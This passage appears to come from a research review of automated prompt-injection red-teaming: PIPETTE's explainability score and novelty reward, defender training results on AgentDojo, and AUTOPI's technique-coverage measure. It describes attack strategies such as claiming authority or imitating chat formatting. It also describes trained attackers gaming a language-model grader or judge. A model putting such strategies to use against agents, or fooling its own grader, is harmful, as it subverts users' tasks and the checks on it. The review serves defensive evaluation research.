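In one attack prompt, a road engineer might ask about cutting down a stop sign, and in another, a parks inspector might ask about removing a bench. The prompts may share hardly any words, but a good description of each would be that the writer claims an official role to make the request seem legitimate, so the two descriptions would have nearly the same vector.

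Suppose each vector has only three numbers and the dictionary has two components, authority at (1, 0, 0) and fiction at (0, 1, 0). With the dictionary fixed and a penalty of 0.1, the best weights for three new attacks are as follows.

| New attack | Its vector | Weight on authority | Weight on fiction | Error plus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims authority | (1, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Claims authority within a story | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
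| Works in some other way | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The dictionary represents the second attack as a combination of familiar components but cannot represent the third at all. A component pointing at (0.8, 0.6, 0) would lower the second attack's loss to 0.095. If many training attacks put a claim of authority inside a story, the algorithm may therefore store the claim and the story as one component, so the number of components is not a reliable count of strategies in the ordinary sense.

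### How the explainability score works

Real vectors are less tidy than this. Even an attack with a new strategy will get some weight on loosely related components, which is why He and colleagues added the language model in the fifth step. It sees the five components with the largest weights and divides each record into parts, some critical and some not. Critical parts count double. The share of this weighted total that the components cover determines a rating from 1 to 5:

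| Share covered | Rating |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | 5 |
| 85% to 95% | 4 |
| 75% to 85% | 3 |
| 30% to 75% | 2 |
| Below 30% | 1 |

The rating falls by one if any critical part has no match, though never below 1. He and colleagues rescale the rating to run from 0 to 1 and average it over the attack's records to get the explainability score. This score is near 1 for an attack made of known components and near 0 for one that cannot be explained using the dictionary.

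The scale can make a familiar strategy with one unfamiliar detail look mostly new. Suppose a record has one critical part (a claim to an official role) and one minor part (a reference to some formal procedure). If the dictionary covers only the role, the share covered is two thirds and the rating is 2, which becomes 0.25 if the rescaling is linear. An attack that combines two known strategies for the first time gets a rescaled score of 1, as though it contained nothing new, because the score reflects only new parts and not new combinations.

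### Whether new attacks recombine old strategies

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* hypothesises that new jailbreaks mostly reuse and recombine the skills found in earlier ones. If so, a defender could prepare for future attacks by learning the existing skills thoroughly. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, cite the study as finding that, with the same amount of training data, defenders resisted unseen jailbreaks better when the training attacks covered more skills. The agents in *Claudini* likewise made most of their progress by recombining earlier methods.

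The defence result is more convincing than a high explainability score would be, because a dictionary can explain too much. A component described as "makes the request seem acceptable" would match every jailbreak. He and colleagues tell the model that names components to avoid names too broad to identify the mechanism, but nothing enforces this. A dictionary can also explain too much if it is too large. If it has as many independent components as the vectors have numbers, it can rebuild any vector exactly, including one for a recipe. PIPETTE has only 32 components for vectors of about a thousand numbers, so this is not a danger there, but it would become one if researchers kept enlarging the dictionary.

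The language models that write and grade the descriptions can also bias the result. A test of the hypothesis should build the dictionary from attacks before some date and score later attacks against it. If the describing model was trained on papers from after that date, it may describe old and new attacks in the same terms, making them look more alike than they are. A lenient grader would exaggerate the similarity further.

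As a control, researchers could score ordinary persuasive texts, such as advertisements and charity appeals. If a dictionary of jailbreak skills explained those as well as it explained new jailbreaks, researchers would learn little about jailbreaks from the high score. They could also build a dictionary of the same size from unrelated texts and see how well it explains the new attacks, or have people grade a sample without knowing the date of each attack.

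PIPETTE provides one piece of evidence that the score can be low. With the same models and number of components, a dictionary built from RL-Hammer's attacks scored only about 0.20 on explaining a set of unseen attacks. A procedure that could explain anything would have scored much higher.

Even if the hypothesis is true, recombination can still matter, because a defender may resist two strategies separately but fail when an attack uses both. An attacker that finds such a combination has done more than reuse an example, although its explainability score would not reflect this.

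### Do more successful attackers train better defenders?

He and colleagues wanted the measure because developers who train defenders on a red team's attacks tend to prefer the attacker that succeeds most often. But if that attacker's extra successes all come from the same strategy, the defender may learn nothing from them.

The same group had already made this argument in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Damianakis and Psounis report its finding that adding attacks from a trained attacker that had clustered on two templates raised a defender's ASR on an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. If the test used the 420 fixed cases that the paper describes elsewhere, a five-point rise could easily be chance. The result does suggest that the extra attacks brought no large benefit.

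*PIPETTE* (He et al.) tests the idea more directly. It runs RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 training cases from AgentDyn, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools, then keeps every successful attack from each method and trains defenders on the two collections. Each defender learns either by RL, with a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one, or by SFT, imitating what the original model did when there was no injection.

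The test used 40 cases from another set, AgentDojo, and three attacks that the defenders had not seen: ChatInject, TAP and a genetic search. ChatInject is a collection of fixed attacks that imitate chat formatting. TAP and the genetic search could each try about 250 attack prompts per case. The last two columns of the table give the highest ASR among the three attacks. PIPETTE-Red is He and colleagues' own attacker.

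| Defender | Attacks came from | Training cases broken | Attacks collected | ASR after RL | ASR after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
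| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE-Red | 41.07% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on twice as many training cases as RL-Hammer. Yet unseen attacks succeeded in 47.5% of test cases against the RL defender trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four settings.

### How much 40 test cases can show

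These rates correspond to 19 failures in 40 cases for the PISmith defender and 11 in 40 for the RL-Hammer defender. Their 95% Wilson intervals, 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%, overlap. Both defenders faced the same cases, so the precision of the difference depends on how many cases broke both. The interval for the 20-point difference is about 8 to 32 points if all 11 cases that broke the RL-Hammer defender also broke the PISmith defender, and −6 to 46 points if none did. The difference would be significant on an exact test only if at least nine of those 11 cases broke both.

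The other three settings add little evidence. On Llama, the PISmith defenders did worse by one case after RL and by two after SFT, and on Qwen the SFT defender did better by one. If the two attackers were equally useful, PISmith would do worse in at least three of four comparisons 31% of the time by chance. The claim that a more successful attacker can produce a worse defender therefore depends on one comparison. The weaker claim, that breaking twice as many training cases brought no visible benefit, fits all the data.

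The test cases were also unusually easy to break. He et al. chose them from cases where a fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B, because running 250 attempts on every case would have cost too much. The rates therefore overestimate how often attacks would succeed across AgentDojo as a whole, but the comparison between defenders is still fair.

An agent can also have a low ASR because it completes fewer tasks of any kind. Before any of this training, Llama finished 40.21% of ordinary tasks with no attack present. After SFT on the attacks from RL-Hammer or PISmith, it finished about 16%, so some of its resistance may be a failure to act.

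### What PIPETTE-Red was rewarded for

PIPETTE-Red earns the usual reward for success and an extra one for novelty, equal to

success × (1 − explainability score)

where success is 1 or 0. Multiplying by success prevents the attacker from earning the extra reward with strange text that doesn't work. Every 25 training steps, the software rebuilds the dictionary, keeping the old records and adding those from attacks that scored below 0.5. A strategy that was new in one period therefore earns little in the next, and the attacker cannot profit by returning to one it used long ago. He and colleagues also kept PISmith's entropy bonus.

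To show whether each attacker kept finding new strategies, a series of dictionaries was built from its successes, each covering 25 more steps of training. Each dictionary was scored on how well it explained the ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first two dictionaries. PIPETTE-Red's score later reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

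These scores are limited evidence of how many strategies an attacker has learned, because ChatInject is one family of attacks and the test measures only whether the attacker found the components that family uses. An attacker with 20 strategies could score badly if none of them involved imitating a chat.

The same describing and grading models also produced both the reward and the score. PIPETTE-Red was rewarded for writing attacks that these models rated as new, not for explaining ChatInject. If it learned to add details that led the models to produce unusual descriptions, its dictionary would fill with varied components, and some might match ChatInject by chance. The grading rules make this possible because a single unfamiliar detail can earn a familiar strategy most of the novelty reward. RL-Hammer had already learned to fool a language-model judge in a similar way. He et al. acknowledge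 that they have not checked the grader against human labels.

Each record quotes the passage that supposedly carries the strategy, so an experimenter could detect this kind of gaming by deleting the passage and sending the attack again. If the attack still works, the passage was probably unnecessary.

The ASR of the defenders is better evidence, because AgentDojo's own programs check whether an attack succeeded. Defenders trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks had the lowest ASR in all four settings and finished more ordinary tasks than the other defenders in three of them. These four settings provide only two independent comparisons, because the RL and SFT defenders for each model learned from the same attacks. If the three attackers were equally useful, the chance that a particular one would come first in both comparisons is one in nine.

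Besides having a different reward, PIPETTE-Red worked on 12 training cases per step, compared with four for the other attackers. Over 250 steps it visited each case about five times on average, while the others visited each less than twice. That could explain why it broke more training cases and perhaps why its attacks were more varied. It also supplied the largest collection for both defenders. Isolating the effect of the novelty reward would require comparing PIPETTE-Red with a version that differs only in lacking that reward, with the collections cut to equal size. He et al. tested the parts of their defence in this way, but not the novelty reward.

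### The complete PIPETTE defence

He and colleagues combined these attacks with a more elaborate way of training the defending agent. The agent learns to reason before it acts, checking whether the last tool output contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's task. Training also gives feedback on individual tokens, encouraging those that would be more likely if the agent had been told to ignore the injection than if it had been told to obey it.

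The genetic search was the strongest attack on the finished defenders:

| Target | As released | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

The reductions on the two larger models are far too big to be chance, even with 40 cases. On Llama, the gap between PIPETTE and the earlier defence is four cases. The defended models finished nearly as many ordinary tasks as the originals, except Llama, which finished slightly more.

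These figures describe the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of attack variety. One ablation on Qwen3-4B gives a hint. ChatInject succeeded against the original model in 46.19% of 420 cases. Ordinary RL on PIPETTE-Red's attacks cut this to 3.57%, and adding the reasoning and token feedback cut it to 1.43%. Most of the gain came without the new training methods. But there is no matching figure for training on attacks from RL-Hammer or PISmith, which might have produced much of the same gain.

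He and colleagues ran the attacker, PIPETTE-Red, against the original model and trained the defender once, without then retraining the attacker. The searches in the final test used a 4-billion-parameter model to write attacks, and a stronger model or more attempts might succeed more often. Training PIPETTE-Red against the finished defender would show whether it could find strategies outside its first collection. He and colleagues suspect that the defender might now resist so well that the attacker would have too few successes to learn from.

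### Counting against a fixed list

Dictionaries learned from different attackers' successes are hard to compare. *AUTOPI* instead uses a fixed list, a classification of prompt injections that Damianakis and Psounis published in *SoK*. It has six broad classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, all defined by how the injected text works, not by what the attacker wants. Coverage is the share of the list with at least one successful attack.

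There is a strong case for counting techniques as well as successes. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind safety report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could have used that technique, but evidently did not use it enough. Damianakis and Psounis also point out that OpenAI judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by inspection. Wallace and colleagues, whose early attackers had narrowed to a few strategies, give examples of the final attacker's different approaches.

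Their own attacker, AUTOPI, needs no training. For each scenario, a language model receives the definitions of sub-techniques one at a time and writes a short injection that uses each one. The full version then rewrites the failed injections, using a judge's explanation of why each one failed. Another version skips the list of sub-techniques and repeatedly refines one well-known attack.

Damianakis and Psounis compared AUTOPI with several other attackers, including *Climbing the Hill*, which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning against increasingly hard targets, and PIMiner, an agent that builds a library of strategies. The target was Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. In the table, ASR is the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeded using no more computing power than AUTOPI's full version. The technique counts come from runs in which the other attackers had more time. The last column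 shows how many different techniques appear, on average, in a set of 98 of an attacker's successes.

| Attacker | ASR | Techniques out of 34 | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Climbing the Hill* | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
| AUTOPI, refining one attack | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AUTOPI, full version | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| AUTOPI, list only | 24.4% | 26 | 21.3 |

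Success and coverage measure different things. *Climbing the Hill* used two thirds as many techniques as the full version of AUTOPI but broke about twice as many scenarios, and over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. The two versions of AUTOPI that search the longest use the same models, so their results differ because of how they search. Given 529 attempts each, the version that refines one attack broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques, and the version that works through the list broke 42.9% with 31.

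AUTOPI's lead over PIMiner depends on how one counts. It is nine techniques across all successes, but only 2.5 when both have 98 successes. On scenarios that the well-known attack could not break, the lead is about five, with 132 successes each.

The paper reports that against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust target, AUTOPI covered 25% to 400% more classes than the other adaptive attackers. AUTOPI covered five classes, and the others covered four, two and one. AUTOPI broke six of 97 scenarios, while *Climbing the Hill* and PIMiner broke five each, so a single further success could have changed the order.

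### Whether the labels favour AUTOPI

The researchers who wrote the list also built an attacker that works through it, so coverage might favour their method. To guard against this, they had Claude Opus 5.5 label every successful attack three times from the text alone, without being told which attacker wrote it. A technique usually counted only if two of the three labels agreed. Measured against labels that one of the researchers had settled by hand, about 89% of the sub-techniques assigned in a single labelling were correct, and 87% of those present were identified.

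They also used embeddings to measure variety, after replacing the goal and its details with placeholders. Across all scenarios, AUTOPI and PIMiner were about equal with one embedding model, and PIMiner was ahead with the other. On the scenarios that the well-known attack could not break, AUTOPI was ahead with both models. Embeddings have the weakness that RL-Hammer exposed, but none of these attackers was rewarded for embedding distance, so they were not optimised to exploit it.

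Counting a technique after one success makes coverage sensitive to rare labelling errors. Suppose an attacker never uses some technique, but one in 200 of its texts is wrongly labelled as using it. Among 400 successes, there is an 87% chance of at least one such error, which would be enough for the technique to count as covered. Attackers with more successes would get more of this false credit, which in this study would mostly favour AUTOPI's rivals. Requiring several successes for each technique, or reporting how often each one succeeds, would make the measure more reliable.

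Coverage also means something different when the attacker is given the list of techniques. AUTOPI read the definitions of its 31 techniques and wrote text to match, rather than discovering them itself. Of the attacks that broke a scenario during the first pass, 73% contained the sub-technique AUTOPI had been told to use. High coverage shows that the target is weak in many ways and that a language model can turn a description into a working attack. It does not show whether training teaches an attacker to find strategies. The 21 techniques of *Climbing the Hill* are more relevant to that question, although its base model had probably read about many of them.

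Unlike a fixed list, a learned dictionary can identify strategies that nobody has listed in advance. It could also test whether a trained attacker has gone beyond its examples. He and colleagues built their dictionary from an attacker's successes and used it to explain other people's attacks. An experimenter could instead build one from an attacker's training examples and use it to explain the attacks that the attacker writes in a held-out test. For an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, its own early successes could replace the training examples.

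A score near 1 would mean the attacker is reusing or recombining strategies it has already seen, even if every word is new. A low score would suggest a new strategy, but only if deleting the unfamiliar passage makes the attack fail.
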